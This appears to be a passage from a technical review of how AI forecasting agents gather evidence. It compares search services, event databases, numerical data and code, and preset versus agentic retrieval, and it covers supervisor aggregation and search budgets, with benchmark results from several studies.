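Under a simple version of the rule, the model would adopt a heavily traded market's price when that price is near 0% or 100% or the market is close to resolving, and would search otherwise. It would forecast from memory only on types of question where it has done worse with search, as GPT-5.2 has on political markets. A developer would have to test these exceptions on new questions before relying on them, because splitting the results by subject and date leaves few cases in each group, and some groups will show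 a loss by chance.

Many questions have no market. FABench could match only 21 of its 254 agent-written questions to a contract, even though the developers had chosen events that many people follow. For the other 233, an agent can only search or answer from memory, and the archive results favour searching when the agent has enough calls to read what it finds.

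## Choosing among web search, knowledge graphs, numerical data and code

A forecaster looking for evidence can use a search engine, which returns pages, an event database, which returns coded records of who did what to whom, or a statistical service, which returns numbers that code can turn into a probability. The best choice depends mostly on the form the evidence takes. For example, news stories report a central banker's hint about interest rates, but last week's petrol price is in a table that few journalists quote.

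### Web search

Web search suits questions whose evidence somebody has written up, which include most judgmental forecasting questions. Its value is hard to measure on the live web because pages and rankings keep changing, so two models tested a week apart retrieve different evidence.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results while the forecasting questions were still open. In September 2026 they selected 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi and Polymarket that were due to close within 14 days and had market prices between 10% and 90%. Every two days until the event, a language model wrote up to four queries per question, one each for the rule and source that would settle it, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. Tao and colleagues sent these queries to four commercial search services. If one service's results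 left a gap, the model could write up to two more queries for that service. The recording produced 614 snapshots and about 131,000 search results, and cost about $130, or less than a dollar a question.

After the questions had resolved, the researchers replayed the snapshots in sequence to four models released before the questions opened. The replay hid anything that showed a question's market price. The models could read the results but could not run their own searches, so they all saw the same evidence. This also means the test covers only preset retrieval.

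The table gives Brier scores for the 144 questions that had settled, at the last snapshot before each event. The evidence came from Tavily, one of the four services.

| Forecaster | No evidence | With evidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 0.035 |
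| Market price | | 0.176 | |

All four models improved with evidence, although the gain was statistically significant only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without evidence, every model did worse than the Brier score of 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, so part of the improvement came from giving up bad guesses. With evidence, three of the models beat 0.25 by about 0.03, and Claude Sonnet 5 beat it by only 0.006.

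The results also depended on the subject. More than half of the snapshots concerned standard sports bets, such as who would win a match or by how much, and on these the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of their deficit came from other subjects, including culture questions about album sales, review scores and awards.

### Comparing search services

Tao and colleagues replayed every snapshot to Gemini 3.8 Flash with results from each of four search services in turn. Serper returns Google's ranked results. Tavily and Parallel, both designed for language-model agents, return page content or extracts chosen to fit the query. Exa searches its own index by meaning instead of by keyword.

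| Service | Price per 1,000 requests | Relevant results | Results with a date | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | $5 | 56% | 56% | 0.212 |
| Exa | $15 | 51% | 39% | 0.213 |
| Tavily | $16 | 66% | 0% | 0.218 |
| Serper | $1 | 42% | 55% | 0.255 |

A result counts as relevant here if its title and snippet contain at least a third of the question's content words.

Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027 when they all read Tavily's results. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of evidence can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. However, a single outlier produces most of each range: the services differ by only 0.006 without Serper, and the models by only 0.003 without Claude Sonnet 5. Serper was significantly worse than Tavily, but the experiment gives little reason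 to prefer any one of the three services other than Serper on accuracy.

Serper's results may also be better than its low score suggests. The models could not open pages and read only the text that each service returned, which disadvantages a service that mostly returns links and snippets. The agents in FABench could open pages, and those that opened more of them gained more from search. An agent that reads full pages might lose much less with Serper than Gemini did. For an agent that can't, the saving is hardly worth it, because Parallel costs only 0.4 cents more per request, or at most 2.4 cents more for the six queries that a snapshot allowed.

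Tao and colleagues chose Tavily as their main service before making any forecasts, because it returned the highest share of relevant results and a language model rated its coverage best. In the forecasts, Parallel and Exa did just as well with fewer relevant results. Across snapshots, the number of results and their relevance were at most weakly related to accuracy. Developers can use measures like these to spot a very poor service, but they are too imprecise to rank good ones.

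The four services returned mostly different pages. Each found about 40 addresses per snapshot, the four together found 133, and four out of five addresses came from only one service. Yet Gemini was almost equally accurate with three of the four, so many of those different pages probably reported the same facts. But when a model missed a decisive public fact, another service had often returned it. Combining services might therefore help on individual questions, though Tao and colleagues did not test this.

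The choice of search service can also change which model looks best. When all four models read the last snapshot without notes from earlier ones, their ranking with Exa's results was uncorrelated with their ranking with Tavily's. All four scored better with Exa, but only Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly, which brought it close to the others. One possible reason is that Tavily gives no publication dates. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 victory for reports on an upcoming match. The change in order may be noise, since there were only four models and three were nearly tied, but a published ranking should at least name the search service used.

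### What tournament bots show about services

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared search services in a live tournament by running eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1, an older model, with different search setups. On a scale where zero is average accuracy, the bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 3.47 and the one using AskNews, a news-retrieval service, scored 3.23. Their 95% intervals, −2.04 to 8.99 and −0.29 to 6.76, overlap almost completely, and Metaculus concluded that no provider was clearly better than another. An earlier Metaculus analysis, *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?* (May 2026), covered three seasons and also found no consistent winner.

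This is weaker evidence that the services are equally good than it seems. One of the eleven bots did no research, and its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews. Since the test could not clearly separate a good news service from no news, it could easily miss a difference between two good services.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's built-in search and two versions of Exa did clearly worse than AskNews, whose interval lay entirely above theirs. As in ForecastGym, no option was clearly best, but some were bad. Exa was among the best services in ForecastGym, so how a developer uses a service may matter as much as which one they choose.

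Metaculus has more often recommended using several services together. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, 39 developers from the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of them prize winners, described how they had built their bots. The newsletter Metaculus' *FutureEval* summarized the lesson as "Breadth is the predictor." The number of research services a bot used correlated with its total score at 0.42. Winners used an average of 1.75 services, compared with one for the others.

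In the next survey, which covered 42 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found a weaker correlation of 0.19 between the number of sources and the average score, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The two results are compatible, because with about 40 bots the 95% interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.42 and roughly −0.12 to 0.47 for one of 0.19. The autumn survey used the total score, which rewards a bot for answering more questions as well as for answering them accurately, so some of its correlation may reflect how reliably bots submitted forecasts.

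Neither survey shows that adding a service improves a forecast. Developers who connect several services probably also work harder on the rest of their bots, and in spring the hours spent on a bot correlated with its score more strongly (0.32) than the number of sources did. Among research methods, web scraping, in which the bot fetches pages itself, had the strongest correlation with score (0.33). That fits FABench's finding about reading full pages, but none of the 33 features in the survey remained significant after Metaculus corrected for testing so many.

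### Event databases and knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. A temporal knowledge graph adds a date, so each record has four parts,

$$(s, r, o, t),$$

for subject, relation, object and time. The Bank of Korea's decision in July would be (Bank of Korea, raises, interest rate, July 16, 2026). An event database is a large collection of such records, usually with a fixed list of permitted relations. GDELT, the best-known one, uses software to extract events from the world's news and assigns each a code for an action such as making a statement, providing aid or protesting.

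A query fills in some of the four parts and leaves the others open. An agent might ask for every record since January in which one government threatened another, and get back a list of dated rows that it can count or sort. To forecast, it leaves a future relation open:

$$(\text{country A},\ ?,\ \text{country B},\ \text{next week}).$$

The simplest way to predict a missing relation in a knowledge graph is to choose the most frequent one in the recent past. More elaborate models learn sequences, for example that threats between certain countries tend to precede sanctions. Event records suit questions about frequent, comparable actions, such as protests, sanctions and official visits. They work poorly for one-off events because the event codes leave out details, such as whether a "consultation" brought the two sides close to a deal.

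In 2024 Ye and colleagues published MIRAI, a benchmark in which language-model agents use GDELT records and news articles to predict how pairs of countries will act towards each other on a future date. They tested agents that called a single function at each step, for example to count events of one type, against agents that wrote a block of Python combining many calls. With Python, an agent could compare a year of relations among a dozen countries in one step. Code helped GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, but weaker models did worse with it because they often wrote faulty programs. Current models make such errors far less often, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

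The closest recent successor is *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose agents can search a store of dated articles and extracted events. It contains 345 resolved questions, 14,141 articles and 8,087 events. Each forecast date is halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, and the benchmark hides everything dated later. In some settings, the agent must also build a causal graph before answering. Each node is a dated event, and each arrow represents one event causing, enabling or preventing another.

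They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 120 of the questions. They then dropped each model's forecasts on questions that had opened before its knowledge cutoff, which left 525 forecasts in each setting. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers.

| Setting | Accuracy | Key events recovered | Cited sources that proved relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 58.7% | | |
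| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | 4.9% | |
| Search | 68.8% | | 62.9% |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |

Search raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but requiring the models to build a knowledge graph as well lowered it by more than four points, or 23 of the 525 forecasts. Chi and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for this loss, and the models all answered questions from the same pool, so it is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. Still, all six models had lower accuracy and worse Brier scores when they had to build a graph. The average Brier score, weighted by the number of questions per model, was about 0.24 closed-book, 0.20 with search, and 0.22 with search and a graph.

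Chi and colleagues say the graph helps agents recover more of the key events. They had an agent study each question after it resolved and list the events that had mattered most, then checked how many of the top five appeared in the forecasting agent's graph with a date no more than seven days off. Agents with search and a graph recovered 9.8% of these top-five events, or about one for every two questions.

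However, the table cannot show that the graph helped an agent find these events. The measure is scored from the graph, so an agent that searched without building one has no score. Agents built graphs in both scored settings, so the rise from 4.9% to 9.8% is the effect of search. The graph does provide a record of which events the agent relied on and how it connected them.

That record may help a developer see why a forecast failed. When agents with search and a graph answered correctly, 62.6% of their cited sources were relevant, compared with 48.0% when they answered incorrectly. For agents with only search, the figures were close, at 63.7% and 61.5%. Relevance depends on a list of sources compiled after the event, so a developer cannot use this measure to identify unreliable forecasts while the question is still open.

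Chi and colleagues suggest that the graph did not improve accuracy because the agent still had to weigh conflicting causes and turn them into a probability. Work on the graph may also have replaced some of the searching, which would explain the drop in relevant sources. Either way, the evidence so far does not justify making an agent build a causal graph if the only aim is an accurate forecast.

In the study, human reviewers also checked 492 of the machine-made event records in the reference graphs. They accepted 68%, rejected 23% for factual errors and left 9% unresolved. The most common error was a source that did not support the event, followed by a wrong date and by an event the reviewers could not confirm had happened as described. An agent that treats such records as facts would take in many errors, so it should be able to open the article behind any record that matters to its forecast.

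### Numerical data and code

Web search often misses numbers that would settle a question. One ForecastGym question asked about an album's first-week sales. All four search services returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market put the probability of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. Numbers like these appear in sales trackers, streaming counts and data dashboards, which search services index poorly.

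An agent can get some numerical data with a series lookup, a tool call that names a data series and a date range and returns dated values. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has separate lookup tools for different sources, including one for share prices from Yahoo Finance. In a backtest, the tool cuts each series off at the forecast date.

Code can then turn the values into a forecast. One question in Metaculus's spring tournament asked for the average US petrol price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. Suppose the question had been whether the average would exceed $4.10, and three of the month's four weekly prices were already out, with an average of $4.08. The last price would then have to exceed

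$$4 \times 4.10 - 3 \times 4.08 = \$4.16.$$

Suppose an agent must forecast whether the price of petrol will be above $4.16 in a week. If the latest price was $4.11, the agent has to estimate the chance of a rise of more than five cents. A news story about rising petrol prices would not give the agent the latest price.

The next step is to calculate a base rate. Suppose the price rose by more than five cents in 6 of the past 52 weeks. The simple estimate is 6/52, or about 12%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A common adjustment adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives 7/54, or 13%. The adjustment matters most for an event that has never happened, since the simple estimate would be zero. Choosing which weeks to count is harder. If oil prices have just jumped, the agent should probably look only at weeks that followed a similar jump,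 even though that leaves fewer weeks to count.

Where there are too few comparable cases to count, a small statistical model can help. Suppose a share costs \$100, its daily changes have a standard deviation of 2%, and the question is whether it will be above \$110 after 20 trading days. If the daily changes are independent and have no upward or downward trend, their standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so

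$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(110/100)}{0.02\sqrt{20}}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.07) \approx 0.14,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Web search can still improve this estimate. If the agent finds that the company will report earnings during those 20 days, and its share price typically moves by about 8% on such days, the standard deviation over the whole period rises from about 9% to 12%. The probability rises to about 21%, even though the agent has no idea whether the earnings will be good or bad.

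Calculations like these suit questions about prices, economic statistics, weather records and anything else with a long, regular history. ForecastBench contains many such questions, and in 2024 adding news to the prompt made models worse at them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used 200 questions of this kind to test a baseline that had no language model and gave the historical Yes rate for each type of question. The baseline scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.174. Murphy's agent scored 62.7, or about 0.139, a statistically significant improvement. Foresight-32B, another agent with search and tools, had answered half of the questions and scored 57.6 on them, slightly below the baseline's 59.9 on the same half.

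Tools therefore don't guarantee that a model will beat a simple count. Murphy's comparison also doesn't show how much of the agent's gain came from looking up data series, because the agent could search the web too and its final forecast combined several runs.

Adding the historical Yes rates to the agent's prompt made almost no difference to its accuracy. Murphy attributes this to the agent already finding better data. In the spring bot survey, Metaculus likewise found almost no correlation (0.02) between a bot's score and whether it explicitly estimated base rates. The average for a broad type of question is a sensible fallback, but it adds little once an agent can look up the history of the particular series.

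### Finding the text that a data series needs

A series can also mislead if something is about to break its pattern. Electricity use may have followed the same daily cycle for months, but a forecaster who knows a heat wave is coming should predict higher use. Context is Key (Williams et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 71 tasks that each pair a numerical series with text needed to forecast it well. Language models that read both could beat statistical forecasting methods that used only the numbers.

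The benchmark put the necessary passage in the prompt, so it tested only whether a model could use the text. Dr-CiK, which Tang, Williams and colleagues published in 2026, also requires the agent to retrieve the supporting text before it forecasts the series. Tao and colleagues cite it as one of two studies in which retrieved evidence could make forecasts worse. Gains measured with the right passage already in the prompt are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will forecast when it has to find the passage itself.

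The safest design is probably for the agent to calculate a forecast from the data series first and then search for specific reasons to change it, such as a scheduled announcement, a strike or a change in how an agency measures the figure. The agent can then compare its adjusted forecast with the calculated one and check whether the text it found justifies the difference.

### A library of earlier findings

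An agent that answers many questions can also reuse facts from earlier research. FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* describes a library of about 52,000 findings that a forecasting company extracted from 4,517 rationales written by its agents. Each finding can be checked and understood on its own, such as a statement of which entries appeared in a bill's official record on a given day. The library leaves out the original agent's reasoning and probability.

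In the test, an agent revised its existing forecast after reading relevant findings that the system selected, all dated no later than the forecast date. With the full library, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved by 0.0022 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.0166. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain grew each time the library expanded, from 0.0004 to 0.0019, 0.0098 and finally 0.0166. Claude Opus 5 received an average of 39 findings per question and judged about nine of them both relevant and new.

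FutureSearch argues that accuracy depends more on research than on reasoning, and two of its other results support this. It repeated only the final forecasting step on the same findings and found that this step accounted for 22 to 29% of the variance between complete runs. The web research accounted for the rest. It also compared the facts found by Claude Opus 5 and a lower setting of GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 questions. Claude Opus 5 alone found 23.7% of the decisive facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 7.5%. It makes sense that GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed more of them, would gain more from a shared library.

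A library helps because a fact that one run is unlikely to find becomes likely to turn up over many runs. If each run has a chance $p$ of finding it, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each run has a 5% chance of finding the fact, 14 runs give a slightly better than even chance that at least one will find it.

But the measured gain depends on which questions those runs covered. FutureSearch extracted the findings from research on 1,515 questions in BTF-3, its set of resolved questions, and does not describe a separate set of test questions. It excluded findings from the run being revised, but not findings from other agents' runs on the same question. There were about three rationales per question, so some of the improvement may come from several agents sharing their work on one question, which is useful but requires running them all.

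The more ambitious claim is that a library of old research will improve forecasts on new questions. A fact about a court order or an official calendar could be relevant to many new questions, but most findings go out of date, and a new question may have little in common with earlier ones. To measure the benefit, FutureSearch would have to build the library from one set of questions and test it on another set that no agent had researched.

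## Preset retrieval steps or an agent that plans its own searches

Either the developer decides in advance how a forecasting model searches its sources (preset retrieval), or the model decides as it goes (agentic search). Agentic search has usually produced more accurate forecasts, though often by a small margin. It also costs more per question and gives less repeatable results.

### A preset pipeline

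Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built the best-known preset pipeline in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). One of their sample questions, from April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1. SpaceX had just called off a launch because of a frozen valve.

In the pipeline's first step, a language model writes search queries from two prompts. With one, it writes queries about the question as a whole, and with the other, it breaks the question into sub-questions and writes a query for each. For Starship, the sub-questions might cover the valve repair, the weather and the terms of the launch licence. Halawi and colleagues kept both prompts because the queries they produced had little overlap.

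A program sends the queries to two news services. GPT-3.5, a cheap model at the time, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the program discards articles with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, keeping the details relevant to the question. The 15 most relevant summaries go into the forecasting prompt. Halawi and colleagues chose that number because it gave the lowest Brier score on a separate set of questions.

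The forecasting prompt tells the model to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, and check its answer against base rates and for overconfidence. GPT-4 produces three forecasts, each from a different version of this prompt, and a fine-tuned copy produces three more. The system combines all six with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values.

On 914 test questions, the full system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the pooled forecasts of people on the same platforms. When Halawi and colleagues removed the fine-tuned model, the score rose to 0.186. When they also removed retrieval, it rose by another 0.020 to 0.206, almost three times the increase from removing the fine-tuned model.

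The pipeline cannot search again when its results are poor, but it can count the relevant articles and skip the question if there are too few. On the development questions, the pipeline did better relative to the human crowd when it had more articles, but this pattern did not hold on the test questions. Although requiring at least five relevant articles improved the pipeline's score to 0.175, the crowd scored 0.142 on those questions, and the gap between them grew slightly.

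In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a simpler design. They split a million saved news articles into passages of 512 tokens and had a model convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. For each question, a program found the five passages closest in meaning and added them to the prompt. The questions were open-ended, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025.

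Chandak and colleagues found that retrieval raised the share of correct answers by 9 to 18% across models of different families and sizes. To keep the answers from leaking into the retrieved articles, they used only articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date, so a live forecaster with fresher news might gain more from retrieval.

The improvement levelled off after five passages, or about 2,600 tokens of text. One likely reason is that passages chosen for their similarity to the same question tend to repeat each other. The system would need a different query to find new information, and an agent can write one after seeing what the first query missed.

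### An agentic system

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives each question to ten independent agents. Each agent decides whether to search, what to search for and when to answer. On the Starship question, an agent that read about the frozen valve could look up how long such repairs take, then check whether SpaceX had announced a new date.

A supervisor model then reads the reasoning of all ten agents and looks for disagreements, for example over a base rate. It runs its own searches to settle them, produces a revised forecast, and rates its confidence in the revision as high, medium or low. The system uses the revised forecast only if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the plain average of the ten agents' forecasts.

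The last step is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%. In one case, OpenAI's o3 estimated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then gave it 97% to last a month, partly to allow for unknowns. The system corrects for hedging with Platt scaling, which in this form replaces a probability $p$ with

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^{a}}{p^{a} + (1-p)^{a}}.$$

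When $a$ is greater than 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set $a$ to $\sqrt{3}$, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, one of 95% becomes 99.4%, and one of 50% stays the same. The correction makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single agent scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140 (lower is better). Recalibrating that average improved the score to 0.1076 without extra searching.

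### Preset and agentic search on the same questions

Alur and colleagues also compared preset and agentic search on ForecastBench, leaving out the supervisor and recalibration. In the preset version, the model wrote three queries in advance and received the results as fixed context. They ran both versions with two unnamed commercial search services.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
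| Preset search | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Agentic search | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

Agentic search improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service. Switching from service B to service A improved it slightly more, by about 0.0042, and preset search with service A beat agentic search with service B. An agent that uses a poor search service could therefore do worse than a system that sends three fixed queries to a good one.

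Each column keeps the service and the questions the same, so the difference between its last two rows comes from the search procedure. Unlike the preset version, the agents could both react to what they found and run more than three searches. A preset version with twenty queries would have shown how much of the gain came from searching more. The best-scoring agents also had access to Bridgewater's internal news collection, which may explain part of their lead.

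A gain of 0.0034 is small, equivalent to correcting an error of about six percentage points on every question. Chance can also produce differences of a similar size. Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.1182 and 0.1199 for the same single-agent baseline on the same questions. The agents' lead is more believable because it appeared with both services, but the test used one older model and questions from July 2024. Current models may be better both at planning their own searches and at writing queries in advance.

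A live test in August 2025 showed a much larger effect, but it compared agentic search with no search. On 64 prediction markets that closed within days, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. Leakage cannot explain the difference. The score without search is much worse than the score from answering 0.5 to every question. The short deadlines made recent news unusually important, and recalibration may have made wrong guesses worse by pushing them further from 50%.

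*FutureSim* includes a more recent comparison, in which GPT-5.5 forecast each question one day before it resolved. The model did better with agentic search than with a single retrieval query, where its skill score was strongly negative. A negative score on this benchmark is worse than the score for giving no probability to any outcome, so the model must have been confident in wrong answers. However, a single query is a weak form of preset retrieval, and Halawi and colleagues' pipeline would probably have found more.

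### Whether a supervisor should search

Alur and colleagues tried three kinds of supervisor on the ten forecasts:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The supervisors that could not search did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues read their reasoning and found that the supervisors gave too much weight to outlying opinions. A supervisor that can search can handle an outlier better by checking whether the claim behind it is true.

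Murphy reports the opposite in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. A supervisor modelled on the AIA Forecaster's, with its own search access, did worse than a plain average on ForecastBench. Murphy describes this result as preliminary and gives no scores, so it is weak evidence, but the gain it contradicts is only 0.0015.

Murphy's supervisor was given the agents' reasoning but not their probabilities, and Murphy does not mention a rule for discarding low-confidence revisions. The AIA Forecaster uses the average unless the supervisor is highly confident, which limits how much a bad supervisor can worsen the forecast.

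The plain average is the sensible default for most developers. Alur and colleagues found that a median or trimmed mean scored within 0.0002 of the average. A searching supervisor is worth adding only if it beats the average on the developer's own questions.

### Agents and research gathered beforehand

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to rely on someone else's research. Their benchmark, BTF-2, contains 1,417 questions from October 2025 and a frozen collection of web pages for agents to search.

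The agents could make up to ten rounds of tool calls, with several searches or page reads in each round. A typical agent made 10 to 20 calls in five or six minutes. It received 50 to 300 search snippets, read 5 to 20 pages in full, and processed 80,000 to 200,000 tokens. The average cost per question ranged from \$0.14 for Grok 4.20 Beta to \$0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Liptay and colleagues then gave the same models research summaries that an earlier project had gathered from the live web, and did not let them search. In the last two columns of the table, the first Brier score is for the model's own research and the second is for the supplied summaries.

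| Model | Own research | Gathered research | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.005, 0.015 | 0.073, 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.012, 0.012 | 0.067, 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.010, 0.026 | 0.057, 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.003, 0.020 | 0.039, 0.056 |

Refinement measures how well a model's forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, so higher is better. On these questions, the Brier score is roughly 0.198 plus the calibration error minus the refinement.

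Liptay and colleagues conclude that the models did significantly worse with the gathered research. The table clearly supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. The other three models' scores changed by 0.005 or less, and two improved slightly.

The last two columns suggest another explanation. Three of the four models had higher refinement with the gathered research, which suggests that it contained useful facts their own searches had missed. But GPT-5.4 and Grok lost most or all of that benefit through worse calibration, which a developer can often correct afterwards. If recalibration removed all of the calibration error, GPT-5.4 would score 0.130 with the gathered research and 0.141 with its own. Claude Opus 4.6 would still do better with its own research, at 0.126 compared with 0.138.

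The prompt made a difference too. When Liptay and colleagues added forecasting advice to it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the gathered research, scored 0.129, slightly better than the best agent. Claude Opus 4.6, doing its own research, stayed at 0.131 with the same advice.

These results show that the model that forecasts need not be the one that searches, so a developer can pay for good research once and have several models forecast from it. They do not show that a cheap preset pipeline can match an agent, because the summaries came from earlier research on each question.

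### One question handled both ways

One BTF-2 question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union, ASUU, would call a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days, starting between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Liptay and colleagues published the full record of Claude Opus 4.6's research.

The agent began with three broad searches and learned that the union had started a two-week warning strike on October 13. In one of its working notes, it wrongly concluded that this strike had already settled the question. It then noticed that the strike had begun two days too early to count, and searched for what would happen when it ended. It found that the union's president had threatened that the next phase would be "total", and it looked up a meeting where the union's leaders would decide what to do. It answered 72%. The union suspended the strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with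 the government in December, so the answer was No.

Nobody has published a run of Halawi and colleagues' pipeline on this question, so this account is inferred from its steps. The model would write queries about the strike and negotiations, and perhaps a sub-question about how earlier warning strikes had ended. Most of the 15 summaries would probably describe the current strike. The forecasting model might detect the problem with the dates, but it could not then search for the union's next step.

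The sub-question about earlier strikes could still have given the pipeline an advantage. After ASUU suspends a warning strike, it usually gives the government several weeks, but the agent's reasoning left out this pattern. A stronger system that Liptay and colleagues built included both the pattern and the universities' Christmas closure in its reasoning, and forecast 30%.

Agents can follow a lead too narrowly. Asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 17 searches about the bill's number and its progress through the chamber. None mentioned the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. The agent gave a probability of 30%, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. In a second run, the agent found the summit through a broader query but still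 gave only 35%.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both designs by having the agent plan before it searches. The forecaster in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) first builds a simple quantitative model of the question, then searches for the information the model needs. On 37 Polymarket events, it averaged 11.7 searches, about half the 23.9 averaged by a version that searched freely before building its model. The forecaster that planned first scored 0.0802 and the other version scored 0.0882, but with so few events, this difference in accuracy could be chance.

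### When to use each

Preset retrieval is much cheaper than running an agent. The five passages in Chandak and colleagues' prompts come to about 2,600 tokens, while a typical BTF-2 agent processes at least 30 times as much text. Agent costs vary widely. Murphy spent about \$250 on 2,000 agent runs, or about 12.5 cents each. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a run costs about \$1 with a leading model and more than \$3 with the newest models at maximum effort.

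An agent is worth the money only if the possible loss is large enough. Assume a better forecast is worth half the Brier gain times that loss. Alur and colleagues' gain of 0.0034 came from averaging ten runs. If each agent run costs 50 cents more than a preset one, the extra \$5 pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds about \$2,900. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.022 on BTF-2 by doing its own research instead of using the existing summaries. At 55 cents a question, that research pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds \$50.

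Preset retrieval also makes results easier to repeat. A developer can save the retrieved text, change the forecasting prompt and know that different evidence did not cause any change in the answer. In *RAP* (2026), a benchmark on predicting which research topics will attract attention, one model answers from the results of twenty queries prepared in advance. Across three repeats, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the task. For agents, which do the whole investigation again each time, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 points across models and tasks.

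Freezing the web pages, as BTF-2 does, removes only some of this variation. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on 200 difficult questions with the same frozen pages. On 38% of the questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. Developers testing an agent should therefore average several runs before deciding that a change has helped.

The software that runs the model, called a harness, can also affect accuracy. FutureSearch ran GPT-5.5 with the same prompt and questions in its own harness and in OpenAI's. The model's average error was 0.009 lower in OpenAI's harness, at about four times the cost. Switching Claude Opus 4.8 from FutureSearch's harness to Anthropic's made no significant difference at the same effort setting. The choice of harness can therefore matter more than the 0.0034 that Alur and colleagues gained by switching from preset to agentic search.

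The case for agents is strongest when a story is changing quickly, because a new development can change which facts matter. A developer writing queries about the Nigerian strike in September could not have known that the dates of a warning strike would matter. Saved research also goes out of date. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 did much better when it received new articles every day than when its evidence stopped at the first date. That result supports using fresh evidence, which a preset pipeline can also supply if it runs daily. For a large set of questions, a developer could run cheap preset searches every few hours and start an agent only when they return something new.

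## When to stop searching

After each search, an agent must either answer or search again. The value-of-search formula applies at every step, but the agent has to estimate how much it would learn from pages it has not read. Developers handle this in five ways. They can cap the number of calls, let the agent stop when it is confident, or ask for the answer more than once and stop when the answers agree. They can also use past runs to estimate how much another search will help, or train the model on resolved questions so that it learns when to stop.

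### A fixed budget

Almost every harness caps the number of tool calls, if only to limit spending. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested caps of 10 to 50 calls on an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph. Accuracy rose sharply as the cap increased to 30, then levelled off. On the larger of two question sets, a cap of 10 cut the agent off on 118 of 258 questions, compared with only 11 for a cap of 30. The average question took about 13 rounds of tool calls, so a cap near the average would have cut off many of the longer searches.

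*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) estimates that web-search agents would keep 86 to 92% of their accuracy with a cap of 20 searches, and at least 97% with a cap of 40. The estimate counts the successful runs in which the agent found the key document before reaching the cap. It is an upper limit because an agent stopped at the cap might still answer wrongly.

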